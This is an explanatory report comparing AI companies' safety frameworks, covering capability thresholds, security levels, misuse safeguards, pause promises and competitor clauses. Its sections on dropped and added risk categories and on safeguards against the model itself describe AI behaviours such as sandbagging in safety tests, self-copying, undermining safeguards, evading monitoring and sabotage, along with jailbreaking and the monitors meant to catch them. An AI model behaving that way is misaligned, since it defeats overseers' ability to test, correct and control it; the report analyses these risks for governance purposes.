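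Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the entry-level threshold, leaving only a later one for AI able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Shortly before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the entry-level threshold. RSP 3.4 says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, but does not add any.

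Anthropic's public page presents version 3.1 as a clarification. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, while Anthropic meant doubling the progress itself. Doubling progress is harder because it also depends on other things, such as computing power. For those readers, version 3.1 raised the threshold. By Anthropic's account of what it meant, little changed, although Anthropic also notes in the policy's changelog that the revision involved "some substantive changes".

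RSP 3.4 gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If companies use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 18.

Version 3.4 also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI help, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But the lab is only progressing at its old rate, so it has not crossed the threshold under the current text. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest it has sustained without them, over at least three generations of models.

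Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a coherent definition of runaway growth. It also means that AI could do most of a lab's research for years without crossing the threshold, if other obstacles kept the overall pace down. In that case, version 3.4 moves the threshold later than a test based on AI's contribution alone would. Models that could replace the whole research staff would still meet the threshold by its other test.

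One phrase has the opposite effect, by letting Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic relied on expected progress when it declared the threshold met in November.

In 2023, OpenAI included AI research in a wider category called model autonomy. It rated a model High if it could complete open-ended machine-learning tasks in a real codebase that were a significant step towards self-improvement. It rated a model Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, and gave the example of finding and confirming a method that halves the computing power needed.

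Version 2 defines High by the model's effect on the company, which must be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is impossible to tell whether a model would meet this definition sooner or later than the earlier one. A model might complete an impressive task once but be too unreliable to help every researcher, or it might help everyone with routine work but never complete the impressive task.

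OpenAI has also raised its Critical threshold. It now requires either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the jump from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at the faster pace. A system that finds one twofold saving by itself would fall well short of the threshold.

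Google's 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would cross its lower research threshold. The current version requires that AI "substantially" accelerate progress from historical rates and gives no figure. The change could have raised or lowered the threshold, since "substantially" could mean more or less than threefold.

The current thresholds compare as follows.

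| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | Worth a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google | Use of AI has substantially accelerated progress | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |

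Because gains compound, the gap between doubling and a fivefold speed-up is larger than it looks. Anthropic's illustrative figures imply a ninefold gain per year, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain, and five years in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold. The companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but a lab would almost certainly meet Anthropic's test for speed well before OpenAI's.

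### Dangers that joined or left the list

A danger that a company leaves out of its framework has no threshold at all. OpenAI made the largest changes of this kind in 2025, when it adopted five criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
3. **Severe:** the harm would meet OpenAI's definition.
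4. **Net new:** nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm strikes at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for keeping capability thresholds, but persuasion did not, so a model no longer crosses any OpenAI threshold by being persuasive. Previously, a model would have reached High if it was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

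OpenAI argued that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies are societal. It now addresses persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of influence campaigns. The fifth criterion also weighs against including persuasion, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

Five months later Google moved in the opposite direction on persuasion, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. The threshold, which Google labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe expected harm. Google makes much the same observation that the harm builds slowly and society can defend itself, but it treats this as a reason for lighter security and keeps the threshold.

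OpenAI's second criterion has a cost of its own. The 2023 framework included a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", on the assumption that its list of dangers was incomplete. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test cannot become a tracked category under the new rules. The most it can become is a research category, a new class for abilities that OpenAI studies but for which it has set no High or Critical level. There are five:

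- acting for long periods without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing worse in safety tests than in real use;
- copying itself, surviving and gathering resources without human help;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

This was a demotion for nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's reason was that building them requires classified knowledge and rare materials. Self-copying had also been part of a tracked category in 2023, when a model that could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" counted as Critical. OpenAI also defined sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which had no definitions before. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to test it in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume the upper end of what it might be able to do. If a model can undermine its safeguards and is already High or Critical in a tracked category,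 OpenAI's argument for those safeguards must hold despite that ability.

All three companies have given self-copying a smaller role in their frameworks. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and it is not among the thresholds in RSP 3.4. Google's first framework had autonomy as one of its four domains, alongside biology, cyberattacks and AI research, with a level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself. Google has since removed that domain too. These changes made the frameworks more alike by removing a trigger from each, so a model whose main dangerous skill was self-copying would now cross a threshold later or never.

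Anthropic and Google have partly filled the gap with thresholds for models that might resist or deceive the people in charge of them. A model reaches Google's Tracked level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Anthropic's threshold requires that a model have some capacity for subterfuge, and also that staff rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive systems. Anthropic could therefore keep the same model under the threshold by restricting its access. OpenAI has no equivalent threshold and treats the abilities involved as research categories.

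### Outcomes and test scores

Meta and xAI defined their thresholds in other ways. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) started from catastrophic outcomes, such as a break-in at a large, well-defended company that is automated from start to finish, and worked backwards to the steps an attacker would need. It reserved its most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" the outcome.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's threshold depend on what help is available elsewhere. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model would not be unique, so the threshold would rise without any change to its wording. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

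xAI, which makes the Grok models, used numbers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model was fit for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. On a test of honesty called MASK, it had to lie less than half the time. An outsider with the same questions could check either figure, which is more than anyone can do with "substantially accelerating".

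xAI's figures describe how a model behaves, while the other companies' thresholds describe what it can do. A model could become far better at biology and still pass, provided it kept refusing harmful requests. If someone found a way around the refusals, the score would not have shown how much the model knew. xAI's limit also lets a model lie up to half the time, which is generous for a company that wants to know whether it can trust its model's answers.

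### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a lab finishes a model with these abilities:

- With its help, a biology graduate can make a known pathogen, which the graduate could not have done with the tools of 2021.
- It can break into a reasonably well-defended company network without human help, but it cannot find unknown flaws in many critical systems.
- Every researcher at the lab uses it like a strong mid-career engineer, and progress is running at 1.5 times the lab's previous best.
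- In long conversations about money or voting, it changes many people's decisions.
- It can tell when researchers are testing it and can get round simple monitoring. Staff rely on it heavily and give it wide access to internal systems.

The results would differ depending on which company had built the model. OpenAI's column uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The company is rewriting that version because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

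| Ability | Anthropic (RSP 3.4) | OpenAI (PF version 2) | Google (FSF 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Crosses the threshold for known weapons | High | Probably Tracked; Critical if the expected harm is severe |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High | Critical if the expected harm is severe |
| AI research | Does not cross | High | Critical if 1.5 times is "substantially" faster |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical if the expected harm is severe |
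| Evading oversight | Crosses the threshold for misaligned AI | Research category | Tracked |

All three companies would have to respond to the biology result. For each of the other results, at least one company has no threshold or would not find it crossed. Google has a threshold for every ability, but in four of the five rows, whether it has been crossed depends on how Google's staff interpret a word such as "severe". OpenAI's text is more definite in the three areas it tracks but provides no answer in the other two.

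The frameworks would disagree in different ways if the model changed slightly. If automation raised the rate of progress to twice its previous best, the model would meet Anthropic's research threshold and almost certainly Google's. OpenAI would still rate the model High unless it was a superhuman researcher or produced a fivefold speed-up.

Suppose instead that the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, but a team would still need a world-leading specialist to turn it into a working weapon. OpenAI would rate the model Critical because its wording covers developing the pathogen. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers the whole path from design to dispersal, so the model would fall short of it. Google has no separate level for new weapons and would have to decide how much the model helped people with limited resources.

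## Safeguards: how specific the promises are

A capability threshold only matters if the company acts when a model crosses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all have to act on a model that helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen, but outsiders would often struggle to tell whether the companies had kept their promises.

### Three kinds of promise

A company can describe a safeguard in three ways:

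- **A named control** is a particular measure, such as encrypting a model's weights.
- **A required outcome** is a result, such as keeping criminals from stealing the weights, by whatever means the company chooses.
- **A process** is a set of steps, such as writing a report and sending it to a committee.

One test of how specific any promise is, whatever its form, is whether an outsider could tell if the company had kept it. The table applies this test to five promises from the current frameworks.

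| Promise | Kind | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices | Named control | Only with an auditor's access |
| Anthropic: filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Named control with a minimum standard | Only by trying the same attacks on the old and new filters |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Outcome | No, because OpenAI gives no level |
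| Google: a written safety case for a model at a Critical level | Process | Only if Google publishes it |
| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months | Process | Yes |

Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content.

A promise to publish is the easiest to check, but it guarantees very little. If six months pass without a Risk Report, anyone can see that Anthropic is late. But Anthropic could publish on time and describe poor safeguards. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had the same weakness.

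An auditor with access to a company's systems can easily check whether named controls are in place, but this is almost impossible for anyone else. A control can also be in place and achieve nothing, as it would if a company logged every access to its model weights but never read the logs.

Outcomes matter most for safety, but outsiders can check them only if the company says how good the result has to be. Testers could try to disprove the claim that "fewer than one in a hundred expert attacks succeed", but two honest people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

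The verb matters too. A company that "will" do something has promised more than one that "recommends" it or lists measures it "may" use.

### RAND's security levels

RAND ranks security safeguards by the strongest attacker they should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers that the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks |
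| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

RAND also lists concrete measures for each level, which it calls benchmarks. A company that claims to follow SL3 could therefore mean that it has installed those measures, or only that it aims to stop the same attackers. Google means the second. In a footnote to its framework, it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the benchmarks, and points out that RAND never intended the benchmarks as a compliance standard.

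This makes Google's security levels required outcomes, which outsiders can rarely observe. A company that reports no thefts may have excellent security, may have been lucky, or may have failed to notice a theft.

### Anthropic's security promises

Anthropic's first RSP listed specific technical and operational controls for ASL-3, the set of safeguards it now applies to models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons. Version 2.0 replaced the list with an overall standard and requirements for meeting it. Anthropic describes the new text in its changelog as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

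The same update removed a promise to protect models at ASL-2, the level below, against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic argued that ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection.

Anthropic moved many of the details to its website. When version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published 17 security controls that it planned to use for ASL-3, some of which were already in place. For example:

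- Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and each grant would require a hardware security device, a stated justification and an employee's approval.
- Employees' computers would run only approved software.
- Fake model weights would act as bait for intruders.
- Specialists would sweep offices for surveillance devices.

An auditor could check most of these descriptions, which were Anthropic's most specific account of its safeguards. But Anthropic called them "non-binding", so it could have dropped any of them without breaking the RSP.

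Anthropic now argues that lists of controls for future models are "overly rigid", and the website partly supports this. One design Anthropic suggested for its monitoring system used Claude 3 Haiku to scan conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine suspicious ones. A binding rule to use those models would soon have been out of date. But a rule can describe a function without naming a product, as in "No employee can copy the weights alone", which would have stayed current much longer.

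Before version 3.0, Anthropic's RSP included an ASL-4 security standard for more dangerous models, which GovAI equates with SL4. Version 3.0 moved SL4 into Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and kept the existing ASL-3 measures. Current models lost no protection, but Anthropic withdrew a promise to protect future models against theft by states. GovAI also notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so the promise was less specific than it may have looked.

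In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic argued that a company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach. Anthropic also said that it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose. Readers can at least see the gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks is necessary.

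Even the recommendation is conditional. Anthropic writes that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the leading AI companies and their governments all joined such a regime, they would not need to guard against theft by one another.

### Google's recommended levels

Google attaches a recommended security level to each of its Critical Capability Levels:

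- **Level 2+** for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- **Level 3** for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress.
- **Level 4** for AI that could replace any Google team working to improve AI.

In version 3.1, Google introduced level 2+, which builds on SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures "may include" background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The new level raised Google's recommendation in three areas, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 covers.

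Google stops at 2+ for biological weapons because it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. State hackers might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but Google stops at 2+ there too because it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would harm innovation too much. Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could help create new biological weapons, because it is also worried about well-funded teams.

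Google recommends security levels for "the field of frontier AI", but it can accept a model that falls short of them if it judges the model's security "adequate". Security can count as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company used that rule, they could all pass with weak security.

Google also argues that its recommendations will work only if every frontier company follows them. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to 35%. If all five do so, it falls to 5%.

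The argument is weaker for a company that is ahead of its rivals. If only one company has a model with a dangerous ability, cutting its risk from 10% to 1% cuts the total risk by the same amount. The first company to cross a threshold is in this position, so its security matters most when it has no rivals to coordinate with.

### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI's framework has a long list of security practices. For any model at the High level, OpenAI requires, among other things:

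- multi-factor authentication, and access only for staff who need it;
- several layers of protection, including data encryption and separated networks;
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure;
- staff on call at all hours to respond to incidents;
- regular checks by outside auditors, with key results summarised publicly.

An auditor could check these practices more easily than Google's "adequate" security, and the public summaries would give outsiders some information. But most of the list would suit any large technology company, and OpenAI does not say how strong an attacker the practices must stop. A company could follow all of them and still have its model weights stolen by a state. Google does indicate the attackers, but it does not commit to particular controls. Anthropic refers to the ASL-3 measures it already has, which the RSP describes only as "a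 number of noteworthy security controls".

### How well the safeguards against misuse must work

The main difficulty in preventing misuse is jailbreaking, in which a user phrases a request in a way that gets past the model's refusals.

**Anthropic.** RSP 2.0 required any system open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use and for trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The non-binding plans on its website described four layers:

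1. Access controls match the safeguards to the user.
2. Fast filters check requests and answers as they appear.
3. Slower, more thorough monitoring looks for threats the filters missed.
4. A response team finds and patches new jailbreaks.

RSP 3.4 is more specific in one respect, because it sets a fixed minimum for filters. Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses). "Specifics may change", it adds, but the measures must stay at least as robust.

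A fixed minimum can become inadequate as attackers improve. Filters as good as the originals might fail against the jailbreaks of 2027. Anthropic says it expects to keep users and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

In 2023, OpenAI tested its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls this approach "flawed". The approach mostly measured whether the model refused, as does xAI's limit on restricted answers.

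Version 2 replaced the repeat test with a longer process. OpenAI identifies each plausible way a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards against it, and decides how to measure them and what result is good enough. If the threat is a terrorist using the model to troubleshoot making a biological weapon, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. The evidence could include how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources, or how quickly staff patch a known jailbreak.

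When OpenAI announced version 2, it said the framework had "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. Staff must meet stronger requirements for gathering evidence, but the framework sets no minimum value for any of the measures. OpenAI also describes the safeguards as illustrative and not a checklist. Its staff therefore set the standard for each release themselves.

In April 2025, OpenAI set no safeguard standard for Critical models. For all three tracked areas, it said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

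Google requires a safety case before it widely releases a model at a Critical level. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. It can draw on tests of the safeguards, the size of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether rivals already offer the same ability with weaker protection. A model at the lower Tracked level needs a risk assessment but no safety case.

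A company must write down its reasoning to make a safety case, and a reader who had the document could challenge each step. But Google does not promise to publish its safety cases. The framework says only that an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk, without naming the people involved or saying how much risk they may accept. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical level, so crossing the threshold may produce no visible change.

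### Safeguards against the model itself

The companies' promises differ more on harm that a model could cause without a malicious user, for instance by sabotaging the systems its developers use to monitor it.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattack capability. It can meet this requirement by showing, for example, that the model cannot act alone or that monitors reliably catch harmful behaviour. In one suggested test, red-teamers impersonate a misbehaving AI agent to see whether the monitors notice. A model rated High only for AI research capability automatically triggers security controls but no safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI partly covers this gap with a separate rule that requires a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model can also act for long periods without human direction.

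For a model that can evade basic oversight, Google promises regular risk assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic mostly promises to report. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it plans to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It says it expects to be able to show that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee this. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misalignment for any model that could automate entry-level AI research. GovAI points out that version 3.0 dropped this requirement, although the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

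Anthropic's plans for its automated research threshold are more concrete. They include keeping central logs of all critical AI development work, using AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and making its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Many of these plans also appear in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

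### What a dangerous biology model would trigger

The table compares what each company's current framework requires when a model crosses its main biological threshold, which is the High level for OpenAI and the Critical level for Google.

| | Anthropic (RSP 3.4) | OpenAI (PF version 2) | Google (FSF 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, plus access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties | Whatever "sufficiently minimizes" the risk; examples only | Whatever makes the risk acceptable; examples only |
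| Security | At least as robust as existing ASL-3 measures | A list of required practices | Level 2+ recommended, or another level that Google judges adequate |
| Written evidence | Risk Report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk assessment and safety case |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they choose | "Appropriate governance function" |
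| What the public sees | Risk Report, with redactions | Test results and information about safeguards, possibly redacted or summarised | No required publication of the safety case |

Anthropic is the most specific about misuse and OpenAI about security. Google is the least specific about both.

These differences would matter less than they appear to if something went wrong. For example, if an outside researcher found a jailbreak that got detailed weapons advice from all three companies' models, none of the companies would clearly have broken its promise. Anthropic's filters might still be as good as the originals. OpenAI could say the risk remained sufficiently low because its monitors would have caught a real attacker, and Google could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and Google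 says new information may lead it to update its safety case. But the researcher would have no published pass mark to compare the result with.

### Where the details went

Anthropic's framework is less specific than it was in 2023. Version 1.0 listed controls, version 2.0 replaced them with standards, and version 3.0 moved the strictest security standard into advice for the industry. The main exception is the new minimum for its filters.

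Much of the missing detail now belongs in the Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards that a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next one. This promise is weaker than a requirement in the RSP, because Anthropic can change a safeguard first and explain later. But it covers measures in use and gives readers a record to compare with the next report. Anthropic will also commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

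In 2025, OpenAI made its Preparedness Framework more specific about security and evidence but did not define the standard that safeguards must meet. It has since put new details in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. This document sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

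The new document is more definite about harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. But although a reader can work out which tier a model belongs in, OpenAI does not attach particular safeguards to the tiers. It promises "appropriate" measures for all of them and gives a list of security controls that it describes as non-exhaustive.

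OpenAI also used announcements, rather than a new edition of the Preparedness Framework, to set out its safeguards for the first model it rated Critical. Some of these safeguards are much more precise than anything in version 2 of the framework. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected concerning activity during training. In November, another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described OpenAI's safeguards from research to release.

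Announcements let a company describe new safeguards quickly, but they make changes harder to track. The Preparedness Framework has version numbers, a changelog and an internal procedure for approving revisions. The August post has none of these, and it includes no promise from OpenAI to tell readers if the 30-minute target changes.

Google has moved the least. Version 3.1 of its framework raised the recommended security in three areas and described risk assessments in more detail, but Google still decides when security is adequate and risk is acceptable. Its safety cases could supply the missing detail, but the framework doesn't require Google to show them to anyone outside the company.

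## Promises to stop, and clauses about rivals

A promise to pause could set a company back more than any other promise in its framework, because rivals can keep working while the company waits for its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both made one in 2023. Anthropic has since withdrawn its general promise, OpenAI has rewritten its own, and both frameworks now include clauses about what rivals do.

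### Anthropic's promise in 2023

Anthropic committed in RSP 1.0 (page 2, in bold) to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

The policy also explained how a pause would begin and end. If a test suggested that a model was approaching the next safety level, and the security measures for that level were not in place, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. What happened next depended on the result:

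- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would design a new one and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.
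- If a model already in use proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". Customers would keep their existing models while it lasted.

A footnote in RSP 1.0 said that if another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". RSP 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case public as far as possible. A competitor releasing a model with poor safeguards would not have come close to qualifying as such an emergency.

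Anthropic gave the British government a similar description of the promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* presented the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", and called the pause commitment perhaps the RSP's most notable feature.

### A wider exception in 2024

RSP 2.0 still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic gave itself more ways to avoid stopping entirely. If the required safeguards weren't ready in time, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the model's weights on an isolated network.

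If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. But training could continue without the deployment safeguards, because those mattered only once people were using the model.

The exception for rivals moved to footnote 18 and became much broader. It now applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

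The executive summary did not mention this exception. The summary of RSP 2.1, from March 2025, began with the same unqualified commitment. But that version dropped one possible cause of a pause. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic could not train models at one safety level until it had defined the tests for the next, so an unfinished definition alone would have stopped training.

### What replaced the promise in 2026

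RSP 3.0 removed the general pause commitment and, in an appendix, replaced it with promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. The first three rows of the table summarise these promises, and the last row describes what they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
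| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Nothing about delay |

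Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for the situation in the last row. The promise in the second row no longer holds if even one competitor is careless.

What Anthropic must do when it is uncertain has also changed. RSP 2.0 required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot establish what its rivals are doing. The company acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement.

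The two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines in RSP 3.4 as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help create a new biological weapon but had not crossed that threshold.

GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

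Anthropic may conclude that the risk from the whole industry is high but justify continuing partly because its own models add relatively little to it. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report together with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the RSP.

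Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added in RSP 3.1 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations as well. It explained in its update log that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. Any company is free to stop its own work, so the addition creates no duty to pause. GovAI considers it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional promises.

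### OpenAI's two stopping points

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff rated the risk that remained after safeguards to decide when to stop. OpenAI could deploy a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. It could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk rating to medium or lower.

Version 2 replaced the scores with two rules based on what a model can do. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

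OpenAI's 2023 rule already allowed the release of High models after safeguards. The new rule changes how OpenAI decides that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI used to require a score of medium or lower, and now it requires a judgement that the risk is sufficiently small. Under both rules, only people inside the company make that decision.

The rule for Critical models became stricter in one way. The halt now depends on the model's abilities, so OpenAI cannot avoid it by giving its safeguards a generous score. But OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, so it could shorten the halt by specifying a standard that it already meets.

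Even so, OpenAI's framework has had the most direct instruction to stop of the three main frameworks since February 2026. The company has announced that it will revise the framework, so this may not last.

### Google and Meta

Google's first framework, in 2024, covered cases where a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. Google would pause further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols such as more precise tests, so it could respond without pausing anything.

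The clearest stopping point in Google's current framework is wide release, when a model at a Critical level needs an approved safety case. Google's wording was never as firm as Anthropic's, so Google had less to withdraw.

Meta promised more bluntly in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reached the most serious risk rating if it could not reduce the risk, and not to release a model with the next rating down. But the most serious rating covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise to stop might never apply if a rival's model already offered the same help.

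### The conditions in OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on these conditions:

1. It has been able to "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred.
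2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model, but only under conditions that press summaries tended to omit. OpenAI must keep some safeguards even if the rival has none, and it cannot lower them in secret. If a rival carelessly releases a biology model, OpenAI cannot relax its rules on cyberattacks in response.

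The conditions may still allow a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI were at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and its rival were at 20, the fourth condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21, so most of the restraint has to come from the second condition.

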